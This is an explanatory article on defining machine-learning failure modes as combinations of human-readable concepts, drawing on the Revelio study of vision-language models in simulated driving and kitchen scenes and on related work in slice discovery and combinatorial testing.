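# Failure modes defined as combinations of human-readable concepts

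## Why one wrong answer is not a failure mode

In machine learning, "failure mode" can mean a set of conditions, described in words a person can check, under which a model gives wrong answers most of the time. One example is "a barrier far ahead, under a cloudy sky." A model here is a program that has learned from examples to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. An error is an output that differs from the answer the testers count as correct. All models make errors, and people who look for failure modes want to know which errors belong together and what their inputs have in common.

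*Revealing Interpretable Failure Modes of VLMs*, a May 2026 preprint by Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of this definition. (The International Conference on Machine Learning's site lists it as *Discovering Interpretable Failure Modes of Vision Language Models*.) A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. The paper's software, Revelio, searches for conditions under which VLMs fail in two settings. In the first, the model sees street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA and advises a car to make an emergency stop, slow down or continue. In the second, it answers questions about household dangers in AI-generated kitchen scenes. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. Most of these models have successors by now, so their particular weaknesses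 may be gone, but the definition does not depend on them.

One of the driving pictures shows a cyclist ahead of the car. Gemini 3 Flash advises slowing down. The correct answer is an emergency stop, and when the simulator carries out the model's advice, the car hits the cyclist. (The margin in such scenes is thin. The car travels at 15 miles per hour and a "near" obstacle stands two to four metres in front of it, a gap in which the gentler braking ended in contact in every simulation. Full braking does not avoid contact at two metres either; it counts as correct because it does the least harm of the three options.)

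This picture proves that the error can happen, which is worth knowing when the error is this serious, but it doesn't show a developer what to fix. The scene contains a cyclist, but also a particular town, some weather, a distance and whatever else the simulator included. The wrong answer could depend on any of these, on several at once, or on nothing that would recur in the next picture. At least one version of the model does not seem to fail on cyclists in general. With Gemini 3 Flash set to a medium amount of "thinking" (the reasoning it produces before it answers), Revelio's searches returned 71 sets of conditions that included a cyclist, and their average failure rate was 14.6%. With the same model set to minimal thinking, though, a cyclist plus a large container blocking the lane further on was among the five worst cases that one of the searches found. The picture might be an isolated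 error, or it might be one of a group of failures that share another condition nobody has noticed yet, and we can't tell which from the picture alone.

A developer can test the claim that Gemini 3 Flash, at medium thinking, fails when there is a distant barrier under cloud. Over the sets that contained both conditions, its answers were wrong 65% of the time on average. The developer can collect more cloudy pictures with distant barriers to check whether that rate holds, then remove the cloud to see whether it drops. Unlike a single recorded error, the claim could turn out to be false. That could easily happen here, because only four sets contained both conditions, or about twenty pictures at Revelio's usual five per set. Chaudhary and colleagues treat their figures for pairs as only an indication of direction. The claim also doesn't specify what the model does wrong. In other examples with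 a distant barrier, models made opposite errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called for an emergency stop in fog, while GLM-4.6V-Flash advised driving on at a green light.

### How an average hides a weak group

Most reports of a model's quality give its average accuracy, the share of test inputs that it gets right, rather than individual errors or families of related errors. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) describes such a figure as a weighted average that the largest groups dominate. If a group *g* makes up a share *w<sub>g</sub>* of the test inputs and the model errs on a fraction *e<sub>g</sub>* of that group, then the overall error is the sum of *w<sub>g</sub>* × *e<sub>g</sub>* over all groups. A group with 1% of the inputs can therefore add at most one percentage point to the overall error. A model with 98% accuracy could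 be wrong about every member of that group, with the other percentage point of error coming from the remaining inputs.

Zhang (2026), in *Not All Irregularity Is Equal*, trained two small networks to form the past tense of Japanese verbs, five times each, and both averaged about 97% accuracy. The data contained 3,958 verbs, including 37 whose stem ends in *e* and which double a consonant in the past tense, as *akirekaeru* becomes *akirekaetta*. The networks tended to leave out the doubling and write *akirekaeta*. These 37 verbs are 0.9% of the data, but they account for 16 of the 53 errors that one network made and 22 of the other's 51. Zhang also gives error rates of 43% and 60% for the group, but these are less reliable than the shares of errors because they appear to divide errors pooled over five test runs by the number of such verbs in the whole dataset.

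The same data show why one property may not be enough to identify where the networks fail. Another 119 verbs double the consonant after a stem in *i*, and on the same rough measure the networks failed on about 11% and 5% of those. "Doubles a consonant" alone would be too broad a description. It is harder to say whether the *e* itself matters, because the *e* verbs are also rarer, so the networks had fewer of them to learn from.

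A slice is a subset of a dataset whose members share some property. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car's object detector that misses stop signs in snow. The slice is the set of photographs in the test data that show snowy stop signs. The description "stop signs in snow" also covers photographs that nobody has taken yet, and developers want a failure mode to cover those too.

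### The definition in words

A failure mode is a combination of concepts under which a model's failure rate reaches a stated threshold. The definition has four parts (concepts, combination, error and consistency), and each rules out some cases.

A concept is a property of an input that a person can name and check, such as "cyclist ahead" or "wet road". "The model was too cautious" is also easy to name and check, but it describes the output, so nobody could use it to pick out risky pictures before the model has answered. A combination is a set of concepts that must all be present in the same input, so a distant barrier in sunshine does not match "far barrier under cloud". The set can contain just one concept. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Revelio's list of worst cases included a bus stop by itself.

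An answer is wrong only relative to a ground truth, the answer that someone has decided to count as correct. In the driving scenes, ranked rules determine the ground truth, and an obstacle in the lane outranks a green light. A failure is consistent if the model gets most inputs with the same combination of concepts wrong while everything else about those inputs varies. Chaudhary and colleagues set the threshold at 60%.

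Revelio also requires a description of failure to be realistic, interpretable and systematic. A description is realistic if the situation could arise where the model is used, so Revelio discards combinations that contradict themselves, such as one object being both near and far. It is interpretable if people who know the field can read it, and systematic if the failure recurs. The cyclist picture meets the first two requirements, as would most entries in a log of errors, but one picture cannot show that a failure recurs, however bad the crash.

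The idea is older than Revelio. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) aimed to explain failures with short rules, such as that a detector's error rate on traffic lights is 20% higher when the weather is rainy *and* the light is low. Their bar was lower, though, because a rule only had to cover enough of the errors and raise the error rate by some margin above the model's usual rate. They said the rules were meant to guide engineers, not to predict failures. With a failure-rate threshold above one half, the description does predict failures, because the model will more likely than not get the next such picture wrong.

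### Adversarial examples, clusters and benchmark categories

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model fail. In the standard example, retold in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too slight for a person to see. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that the change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store, and that an altered picture probably no longer matches a photograph of any real scene. The error is reproducible, but it occurs on one engineered input, and people can't write down what is different about that input as a condition because they can't see it.

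The boundary between adversarial examples and failure modes is less clear than the panda example suggests. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that the field has no standard definition of "adversarial example" and prefers one that is based on the attacker's intention and does not require a small change. That definition includes the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that makes a classifier output "toaster" from many viewpoints. "Patch in view" is a condition that a person can name and check, and the error under it may well be consistent. Only realism separates it from "far barrier under cloud", and only to a degree. Drivers encounter clouds naturally, while a patch appears only where an attacker has put one.

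A cluster of similar errors can lack a description of what its members share. Software can sort a model's inputs into groups and find those with high error rates without describing them in words. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, did this with a model that looks for enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. The model's accuracy was 0.87 on the full test set of 22,281 images and 0.61 in the worst of the 15 groups that the software found. The best available description of that group was that the model answers "enlarged" for nearly all of its images, which describes the model's output and not the images themselves. In another group the model caught only 22% of the enlarged hearts, against 47% overall. The paper lists this group's description as "unknown", so a hospital could not tell its radiologists which X-rays to watch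 for.

A group of images without a description can still be useful. Bissoto and colleagues showed, as a proof of concept, that they could reduce the gaps using only the group labels, since retraining a model doesn't require a description in words. Most other responses do require one. Johnson and colleagues call a bare group of photographs "not immediately actionable", because a company has to know that its model fails in snow before it can collect more snowy photographs or delay a launch where it snows. Adding a description afterwards can be difficult. When Johnson and colleagues showed groups to 15 people, they often described the same group differently.

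A benchmark is a fixed collection of test inputs with known answers, which its designers usually sort in advance into named categories, such as time of day or type of question. The score for each category is also an average, so it can hide a smaller group with much lower accuracy. In the X-ray study, ready-made categories such as sex, age, race and the angle of the picture had accuracies between 0.80 and 0.94, all well above the group at 0.61.

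*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends defining subgroups before the test, based on the decision at stake and not on the data. This is sensible, because anyone who looks through enough combinations after the fact will find some that look terrible by luck. In Revelio, people fix the list of concepts beforehand, but a search then chooses which combinations to try, so some may still look bad by luck. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore retested each model's ten worst combinations, using twenty new pictures for each combination. Far more of them held up as failures in the driving scenes than in the kitchens.

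### The engineers' failure mode

The term "failure mode" comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a procedure developed in military and aerospace engineering in the mid-twentieth century. The analyst goes through a machine part by part, lists the ways each part can fail, and works out how each failure would affect the whole machine. For example, a valve's failure modes are sticking open, sticking shut and leaking. In this procedure, a failure mode is the way a part fails, whereas Revelio defines it as the circumstances in which a vision-language model fails.

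Some current work on vision-language models keeps closer to the older sense. *Does It Fail to See or Fail to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors by whether the model failed to perceive the image, recognise the thing in it, or retrieve knowledge about it. The combinations in Revelio are more like those in fault tree analysis, a related method that starts from an unwanted event and works back to the conditions that could jointly produce it. Singla and colleagues name that method as their inspiration. An engineer using the older sense would call "brakes too gently" the failure mode in the cyclist picture, and "cyclist ahead" one of the conditions in which it occurred.

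## What counts as a concept

Counting a model's failures under even plain concepts such as "barrier far ahead" and "cloudy" requires deciding how many metres away a barrier must be to count as "far" and how to tell whether a picture is cloudy. Chaudhary and colleagues start from a scene graph, a structured list of what is in a scene and how those things relate to each other.

### Building a scene graph

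The graph is *G* = (*V*, *E*, *A*). *V* is a set of nodes, one for each physical entity, such as a pedestrian or a traffic light. *E* is a set of edges, each linking two nodes by a relation such as "in front of". *A* attaches attributes to nodes and edges, such as a light's colour or the distance between two objects. The car that carries the camera, called the "ego vehicle", is also a node.

A concept is a small piece of such a graph, and the person who sets up the test defines it in advance. "Cyclist" consists of a cyclist node, the ego node and an edge labelled "front" between them. A modifier overwrites an attribute of something already in the scene without adding objects, as when "rain" replaces the default clear weather.

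The graph for the scene "cyclist ahead, obstruction near, red light, rain" starts with the ego node. "Cyclist" adds a cyclist and a "front" edge, "obstruction near" adds an obstruction and a "near" edge, and "red light" adds a traffic light in front with the attribute "red". "Rain" changes the weather. (Chaudhary and colleagues draw rain as a separate item in this graph, but they describe it in the text as an attribute of a weather entity. The difference is minor.) A picture matches the combination if it contains at least these elements, whatever else it contains. The obstruction in their picture is a green dumpster, but a grey one would also match.

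Every edge in this graph runs from the ego vehicle to one other thing, so the graph would be the same whether the cyclist was beside the dumpster or half hidden behind it. A scene graph can represent "behind the dumpster", but none of Revelio's driving concepts does.

### Thirty driving concepts

Revelio's driving vocabulary has 30 entries in eight categories.

| Category | Concepts |
| --- | --- |
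| Map | Town01, Town02 (two of the simulator's ready-made towns) |
| Intersections and signals | intersection 11–25 m ahead, red light, green light |
| Road obstacles | chain barrier, debris, large container; each has a near version (2–4 m) and a far version (15–25 m) |
| Pedestrians | adult, child, person in a wheelchair, police officer |
| Other road users | cyclist, emergency vehicle |
| Roadside objects | traffic cone, bus stop, garbage bin |
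| Place and distance modifiers | on the sidewalk, on the lane, near, far |
| Weather | clear, heavy rain, light rain, fog, wet road, cloud |

The list treats distance inconsistently. A far barrier is one concept, because the distance is part of the entry, but a far cone is two, "cone" and "far". The number of concepts in a combination therefore depends partly on how the list divides them. A plain "cyclist" has no stated distance, although the correct action depends on it. The separate "near" and "far" apply to whichever object came last, so a reader who sees only the set "cyclist, cone, near" can't tell which object is near.

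Each weather setting also fixes a time of day. Light rain is set in the morning, and the other five settings are at noon. If a model did worse in light rain than in heavy rain, the morning light might be the reason.

### Tags, fixed values and sentences

Graph pieces suit a simulator because software can translate each piece into instructions for building a scene. For existing photographs, researchers often use looser forms, such as tags. A tag is a word or short phrase, such as "grass", that an image-recognition model attaches to a picture. PRIME, a 2024 method by Rezaei and colleagues, builds its descriptions from tags. A tag shows that something is there, but usually not where it is or how far away.

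A concept can also be a value on a fixed dimension, where every picture gets exactly one value. For example, the photo dataset NICO++ pairs each subject with one of six contexts: rock, grass, dim lighting, autumn, water or outdoor. Using one value per picture makes counting easy, but a photo of a bird on a lake in October fits at least three of the six contexts, and NICO++ records only one.

In its freest form, a concept is a whole sentence. In *What could go wrong?*, Csurka, Hayes and colleagues (2024) defined a task they called Language-Based Error Explainability: given a model, a set of images and a long list of sentences, find the sentences that describe images on which the model does badly. Their driving model was a segmentation network, which labels every pixel as road, person, building and so on. It was trained on images of 50 European cities, all in daylight and clear weather. They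 tested it on three harder datasets: WildDash 2, which has difficult visual conditions; IDD, from Indian roads; and ACDC, which has fog, rain, snow and night. They wrote 148 sentences by hand for these datasets, such as "An image taken at night".

A sentence counts as describing a failure mode if the model's average score on the images that fit it falls below the overall average by a set margin. (Like the bar that Singla and colleagues set, this is lower than Revelio's.) The search itself doesn't need the correct answers. It goes as follows:

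1. The software sorts the images into easy and hard ones by the model's own uncertainty.
2. It groups the easy images and the hard images separately, using a version of CLIP, a network that places pictures and texts in one mathematical space so that a picture lies close to a fitting description.
3. It measures how close each sentence lies to the centre of each group.
4. For each hard group it keeps three sentences, either the closest ones or those that fit the hard group better than the most similar easy group.
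5. It pools the sentences from all the hard groups.

Step 4 includes a comparison with an easy group because a sentence can fit the hard images without explaining why they are hard. The variant that simply kept the closest sentences returned "with vehicle on the road" for all three collections, though vehicles were not a weakness in any of them.

The results were middling. According to the workshop version of the paper, by Csurka and colleagues, the best variant for each collection found between 44% and 50% of the sentences that met the criterion, and the best variant was different each time. On ACDC, the variant that found half of them was often wrong, as on average only 31% of the sentences it returned per group met the criterion. The wrong ones included fog and rain, which were in the pictures, but the network's scores in those conditions fell just short of counting as a weakness.

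These components are old, and newer ones would probably match sentences to pictures better. A separate problem is that sentences can be loose. When the researchers had GPT-3.5 write a longer list of 1,016 sentences, it included "taken at night", "mesmerizing moonlight", "spellbound starlight" and "miraculous midnight", which all pick out roughly the same pictures. The software could return only three sentences per group, so it missed some of these and found a smaller share of the qualifying sentences. The list also included an "eclectic" road and "pajama weather". These phrases are easy to read, but they fail as concepts because two people looking at the same photograph would have no way to agree on whether it shows pajama weather.

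### Who or what decides that a concept is present

To compute a failure rate, a tester needs to know which pictures contain the combination of concepts. A generator can put each concept into the picture, a tagger can detect it, or a person can label it.

Revelio relies on generators. For driving, the CARLA simulator places a barrier at a chosen distance, so nobody has to estimate it. This is probably the safest method for distances, but an object can be in the scene without being visible in the picture. One of the worst combinations for Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking was debris far ahead, a large container nearby and an intersection. The container blocks the lane two to four metres from the car, so it may well hide debris fifteen metres or more down the same lane. The intersection may be hard to see too. When the researchers asked this model whether the car was approaching an intersection,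 only 20.9% of its true-or-false answers were right, far worse than guessing. They read this as a failure of perception, and they may be right, but they checked the driving scenes by simulating how the car would move, which doesn't show whether a person would notice the intersection in the picture.

A generator also guarantees only that the requested concepts are present. The simulator adds random surroundings to each scene, so other things may be present as well.

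Image models are less dependable than simulators. For the kitchen scenes, Chaudhary and colleagues joined a stock phrase for each concept into a prompt for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Two of the authors then reviewed 200 pictures. They found image problems in 37 pictures that the tested model had answered correctly, and blamed faulty pictures for 4 of its 21 wrong answers. In total, 41 of the 200 pictures were flawed, though some of the flaws may have been slight. One kind of flaw was a tipped glass with no visible spilled liquid. Another 7 of the wrong answers involved a covered electrical outlet near a toddler, and in several of these the reviewers could not clearly see the cover. So about half of the wrong answers in this sample may not have been the model's fault.

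Testers can use real photographs if a tagger labels them, but the tagger's mistakes carry over into the results. To find out which of their sentences were true of which images, Csurka and colleagues turned each sentence into a yes-or-no question and put it to two vision-language models, OFA and LLaVA. For WildDash 2, they compared the answers with human labels on 74 sentences about objects. Accuracy was highest, at 82.9%, when they accepted a sentence only if both models answered yes. But this rule caught only 37.7% of the cases where the object was present and wrongly accepted 9.5% of the cases where it was absent. A tagger can score well on accuracy by answering no, because most objects are absent from most pictures.

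This can ruin the measurement for a rare concept. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 pictures contain a tram. At those average rates, the tagger would correctly mark about 19 of them and wrongly mark about 90 of the other 950. Fewer than one in five of the marked pictures would show a tram, so the failure rate calculated for pictures with a tram would be based mostly on pictures without one.

Some concepts are much easier to tag. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to classify the weather and the road surface in real driving footage. Against human labels, the model's F1 scores were 0.94 and 0.98. F1 combines the share of true cases a tagger finds with the share of its findings that are true, and a perfect score is 1. This tagger was newer, and weather fills the whole picture, so it is hard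 to say how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the easier task.

Positions are harder to tag. The open-source program that Ramdhan and colleagues started from, *roadscene2vec* (2021), estimates where objects are by projecting the camera picture onto a flat map of the road. The projection assumes that the car is level, so the estimates become unreliable when the car pitches on a bump. The program also assumes that the road has three lanes and that the car is in the middle one. On other roads, the tag "obstacle in my lane" can be wrong even if the program recognises the obstacle. Ramdhan and colleagues corrected this with detailed maps and the positions already recorded in the dataset, which a tester with only dashcam video would not have.

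Human labels are the usual standard for judging the other two methods, but they have weaknesses too. People can label only so many pictures, and they choose labels from a list. WildDash 2 has labels for 81 classes, and Csurka and colleagues dropped 7 of them, such as "static" and "dynamic", as too ambiguous for the models to handle. Labels also depend on what the labeller already knows. The two reviewers of Revelio's kitchens agreed on every picture, but the screen showed them the list of concepts and the expected answer next to each one. They might have missed more outlet covers if they had seen only the pictures.

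### Near, wet roads and Town02

None of Revelio's distance concepts covers the 11 metres between "near" (2–4 m) and "far" (15–25 m). A car at 15 miles per hour crosses that stretch in about 1.6 seconds, and the choice between slowing down and stopping is probably hardest there. We can't infer anything about a barrier at nine metres from the failure rate for far barriers. But the gap also keeps borderline cases out of the test, so every tested distance is clearly near or far.

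Two other projects estimate distance from a single image and sort it into named bands. *GraphSCENE* (2024) generates driving scenarios, and *Work Zones challenge VLM Trajectory Planning* (Liao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies how models plan a path through roadworks. Together with the programs above, they define "near" in five different ways.

| Source | "Near" | An object 20 m ahead is |
| --- | --- | --- |
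| Chaudhary and colleagues | 2–4 m | far |
| *roadscene2vec* | up to 16 ft (4.9 m) | beyond the last band |
| *GraphSCENE* | 5–10 m | visible |
| Liao and colleagues | 10–16 m | visible |
| Ramdhan and colleagues | 18–30 m | near |

Liao and colleagues use the same five band names and the same five numbers (4, 7, 10, 16 and 25) as *roadscene2vec*, but they measure in metres and the older program measures in feet. None of these choices is wrong, and *roadscene2vec* lets its users change the thresholds. But nobody can test the claim "fails on near obstacles" unless it gives the distance in metres.

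The name "wet road" is broader than Revelio's definition, which is a road after rain, at noon, with nothing falling. A person can easily check whether a photograph fits that definition. But most drivers would also call a road wet during heavy rain, which Revelio treats as a different concept. Someone collecting photographs of wet roads to confirm one of Revelio's findings therefore has to leave out the rainy ones, which they wouldn't know from the name alone. Ramdhan and colleagues avoid the confusion by recording weather and road surface separately.

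The choice of word can decide whether a condition appears on a list of failures. Csurka and colleagues use separate sentences for reflections on the road and water on the road. A wet street could fit both, but reflections counted as a weakness in all three photograph collections and water in only one. Some of that difference may be tagging error, because a yes-or-no tagger decided which images fit which sentence.

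The catalogue entry for Town02 is an instruction to render the scene in a particular CARLA map, a compact two-lane town. In Revelio's software, anything that contributes a fragment to a scene's description can be a concept, including the choice of map. Someone who works with CARLA could name Town02 and perhaps recognise it, but the town exists only in simulation. It stands for a bundle of properties that the vocabulary doesn't list, perhaps the width of the street, the buildings or the way the light falls. If a concept must be a property that a person can name and check in an input, Town02 qualifies only inside the simulator. This matters because Town02 is among the concepts most strongly associated with failure for every model in the comparison. It is best treated as a lead for finding which properties of its streets should be named.

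### Who writes the list

Chaudhary and colleagues wrote Revelio's vocabulary themselves, and they call the manual effort their main limitation. They argue, however, that writing a few dozen concepts is less work than labelling the thousands of examples a benchmark needs. They suggest that language models could help. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-3.5, which produced "pajama weather", but somebody would still have to review the list and remove concepts that can't be checked.

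The choice of list strongly affects what a search can find. Csurka and colleagues ran the same network on the same WildDash 2 images with different lists. When they built the sentences from the dataset's object classes, only five qualified: tunnel, bridge, traffic light, bus and snow. With the handwritten list, sentences about night, fog, rain, motion blur and reflections on the road also qualified. The network made the same errors both times, but the first list had no words for most of the conditions behind them.

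Night was a weakness in all three of their collections. Revelio has no concept for night, so its searches could not have reported night as a weakness even if vision-language models do struggle in the dark. Its concepts also include four kinds of pedestrian but no ordinary car.

Ramdhan and colleagues describe how gaps in a vocabulary correspond to the parts of a scene graph. To record a farm animal lying on the road, the graph needs a new kind of node. It needs a new attribute to record that a school bus has its stop sign out, and a new relation to record that cargo is tied to a truck. The school bus example is realistic, since US investigators have opened an inquiry into Waymo's robotaxis over passing stopped school buses. Some conditions don't fit in a single graph. A car that cuts in and then brakes is a sequence of scenes, so Ramdhan and colleagues search for it in a series of graphs.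 In Revelio, by contrast, the model is shown one picture and told that everything else is standing still.

Some of the naming can wait until after the failures have been collected. Liao and colleagues built scene graphs for roadworks pictures on which every model they tested had failed, used software to find recurring pieces of graph, and sorted these into ten groups. People then merged and named the groups, which left eight patterns. This lets the data suggest which arrangements matter, but it still relies on a fixed list of objects, because the graphs could contain only the kinds that the researchers' detector had learned to recognise.

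In Revelio, the list also limits the ground truth, because the ranked rules use only the concepts. If one of the simulator's random additions were in the lane, the rules would not cover it, and a model that braked for it could be marked wrong.

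## How concepts are combined

A combination joins its concepts with "and", so a picture matches only if it contains all of them. Chaudhary and colleagues write a combination as a subset *C* of the vocabulary Γ.

Revelio cannot combine concepts with "or" or "not". If a model fails on far barriers in fog and also fails on them under cloud, it has two failure modes. If it fails on far barriers only where there is no traffic light, Revelio cannot express that condition, because a set lists only the concepts that are present. An absence can be included if someone defines it as a concept, as the kitchen vocabulary does with an electrical outlet that has no cover.

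### Free subsets and fixed dimensions

Each of the 30 driving concepts is either in a combination or out of it, so there are 2<sup>30</sup> possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion. The kitchen vocabulary has three more concepts, so it allows eight times as many.

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) tested image classifiers, which give each picture a single label such as "minivan". Someone who knows the field first lists a few dimensions, such as colour and background, and the values each can take. A combination has exactly one value from every dimension, so the number of combinations is the product of the dimension sizes. In one test, cars came in five colours, against five backgrounds and in four body types, which makes 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 combinations. If the same 14 values could be combined freely, there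 would be 2<sup>14</sup> = 16,384 subsets. Even with one value per dimension, the number of combinations grows exponentially as people add dimensions.

The two schemes also differ in what they can express. "Cyclist ahead" leaves the weather unspecified, but a combination from fixed dimensions specifies a value for every dimension, so it can't express "red cars in forests, whatever the body type". If a classifier fails on red vans in forests, the description alone doesn't show which of the three values matter. Fixed dimensions do have the advantage of ruling out contradictions, such as describing one car as both red and green.

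### Which combinations are valid

Free subsets can contradict themselves, so Chaudhary and colleagues define a function φ that marks each set as valid or invalid. In principle, a set is valid if the generator can produce a picture of it. Rendering every candidate would be slow, so in practice they wrote rules. The driving rules include these:

- A scene can't be in two towns.
- It can't have two kinds of weather that exclude each other, such as rain and clear sky.
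- "Near" can't occur with "far".
- A distance modifier needs an object to apply to.
- "On the sidewalk" needs something that a car could hit, such as a pedestrian.

If these rules allow at most one town, one weather setting and one of "near" and "far", they cut the billion subsets to about 66 million. A single modifier is also not a valid set, and weather counts as a modifier, so Revelio can't report "fog" by itself as a failure mode, even though fog on an empty road is an ordinary scene.

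The kitchen rules specify which concepts depend on others. For example, nothing can spill unless a container has tipped over, and a child can reach for chemicals only if the cabinet has been left open. The rules still allow some contradictions. The prompt text for a concept called "barefoot child safe" puts the child on a "clean dry kitchen floor" with no hazards nearby, while the text for a tipped glass has water pooled on the floor. All five of the worst kitchen combinations listed from one search on Gemini 3 Flash at medium thinking contain both concepts. When both texts are in one prompt, it is hard to know what a correct picture would look like, so the prompt, rather than Gemini, may be responsible for some of the "errors" on such pictures.

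### Testing a small share of the combinations

There are too many valid combinations to test them all. One Revelio search has a budget of 200, and subsets of up to five concepts alone number 174,436 before the validity rules apply. Five concepts is the largest size that its beam search builds by default. Revelio uses its budget mostly near combinations that have already failed often.

Metzen and colleagues instead chose combinations for coverage, using a software engineering method called combinatorial testing. It relies on a covering array, a list of tests with one column for each dimension. IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing* defines a covering array with *k* columns and *v* values per column as one where, for any *t* columns, each of the *v<sup>t</sup>* possible combinations of values appears in at least one row. When *t* = 2, the method is called pairwise testing.

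The car example shows how much pairwise coverage can reduce the number of tests. Every colour has to appear with every background, so at least 25 tests are needed. 25 are also enough if we arrange the body types so that each appears with every colour and every background. If a classifier fails on red cars in forests, one of the 25 tests is certain to include that combination. If it fails only on red vans in forests, the chance that we test one is about one in four.

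For their main experiment, Metzen and colleagues described minivans along five dimensions (viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background), which gave 18,720 combinations. Setting *t* = 3 left 1,230 to test, or 6.6%. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, made 16 pictures for each, and five classifiers labelled them. The classifiers and the generator are now old, but the result is still a good example of why combinations matter.

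One of the worst combinations was a rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. In a larger sample, a classifier called ViT-B/16 labelled 300 of 1,000 such pictures "snowplow". When the researchers changed only the size, colour, weather or background of a plain rear view, the classifier consistently labelled it "minivan". Testing each change separately would therefore have missed the problem.

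A rate of 30% is half of Revelio's threshold, so these minivans would not count as a failure mode there. The rate also depends on the classifier. On pictures from the same prompt, VGG16 labelled 25% as snowplows and ConvNeXt-B only 1%. ConvNeXt-B's low rate suggests that the generator really was drawing minivans. Metzen and colleagues then picked 16 real photographs that fitted the description. The classifiers labelled between six and eight of them as snowplows, and even ConvNeXt-B was wrong on six. Sixteen hand-filtered photographs can't establish a rate, but they show that the error also occurs on real photographs.

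### How many conditions a failure needs

A covering array is a safe shortcut only if a few values are enough to trigger a failure. Evidence suggests that they usually are in ordinary software. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven's controller fails when the power is "high" and the time is 20 minutes, the count is two.

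One study analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. One of the earlier studies covered 342 software recalls of medical devices, but only 109 had enough detail to count the conditions needed to trigger the failure. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in those 109, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, more than 70% of the documented failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. Some famous accidents needed only one. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity was higher than Ariane 4's, which caused a numerical conversion to fail.

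The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Kuhn's employer, calls this pattern the "interaction rule" in *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*. If the rule holds, testers can run far fewer tests. A device with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10<sup>20</sup> possible settings, but Kuhn and colleagues estimated that about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. They noted that the method needs inputs with a small number of distinct values, or ranges that testers can safely treat as one value, and that it may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events. An older NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, called the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

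It is less clear that learned models follow the rule. An ordinary software fault, like the microwave's, tends to be all or nothing, while a network's error rate can shift a little with almost any property of a picture. *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep-learning systems, treats the rule as an assumption of combinatorial testing. The minivans are consistent with the rule, but in the statistical analysis by Metzen and colleagues, it took at least three of the five dimensions to explain most of the variation in the "snowplow" answers. Pairwise testing could easily have missed these errors.

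The protection a covering array offers also depends on how people divide conditions into concepts, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about pictures. Revelio's driving vocabulary would have this problem, because it counts a far barrier as one concept and a far cone as two. A test of all pairs would have to include a far barrier under cloud but might never include a far cone under cloud.

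### Leaving out concepts that make no difference

A combination can also contain unnecessary concepts. Suppose a model fails on bus stops in all weather. "Bus stop, cloudy" will then reach the threshold too, and a developer who reads it may waste time collecting cloudy photographs. A combination is minimal if dropping any one of its concepts clearly lowers the failure rate.

Without a rule of this kind, there is nearly always a longer description that looks at least as bad, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that all the pictures come from one distribution, such as a fixed collection of photographs, and that a share *p* of the bus-stop pictures are cloudy. If *f* is the failure rate, then

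*f*(bus stop) = *p* × *f*(bus stop, cloudy) + (1 − *p*) × *f*(bus stop, not cloudy).

When a group of pictures is split in two by another concept, its failure rate is the weighted average of the two narrower groups' rates, so at least one of them must fail at least as often as the whole group. If half of the pictures are cloudy, the overall rate is 60% and the rate without cloud is 50%, then the rate with cloud has to be 70%. If cloud makes no difference, both narrower groups fail 60% of the time, so both reach a threshold of 60%. We can then split each group again by a third concept. A search based only on failure rate will therefore drift towards long descriptions, which also rest on fewer pictures.

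Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, built a rule against needless concepts into their definition. (The conference version appeared in 2024.) Their method handles one class of pictures at a time, such as apes. A tagging model lists what is in each picture, and the software drops the rare tags, which leaves about 100 per class. It then goes through every set of up to four tags. A set is a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

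1. At least *s* pictures of the class have all the tags in the set.
2. The classifier's accuracy on those pictures is at least *a* percentage points below its accuracy on the whole class.
3. Dropping any one tag gives a group on which accuracy is clearly higher. The required difference is 10 points for a set of two tags, 5 points for three and 2.5 points for four.

In an example from Rezaei and colleagues, a classifier recognised 86.23% of all apes, but only 41.88% of those in pictures tagged "black", "hang" and "branch". They then measured accuracy for every subset of these tags on pictures they hadn't used in the search.

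| Tags that the picture must have | Accuracy on unseen ape pictures |
| --- | --- |
| black | 73.2% |
| hang | 70.1% |
| branch | 69.2% |
| hang, branch | 56.3% |
| hang, black | 56.3% |
| branch, black | 54.7% |
| hang, branch, black | 41.2% |

Dropping any tag from the full set raises accuracy by at least 13 points, well over the 5 that the third condition requires. So all three tags belong in the description. (The failure rate for the full set is about 59%, just short of Revelio's threshold. PRIME requires a drop below the class average, not a fixed rate.)

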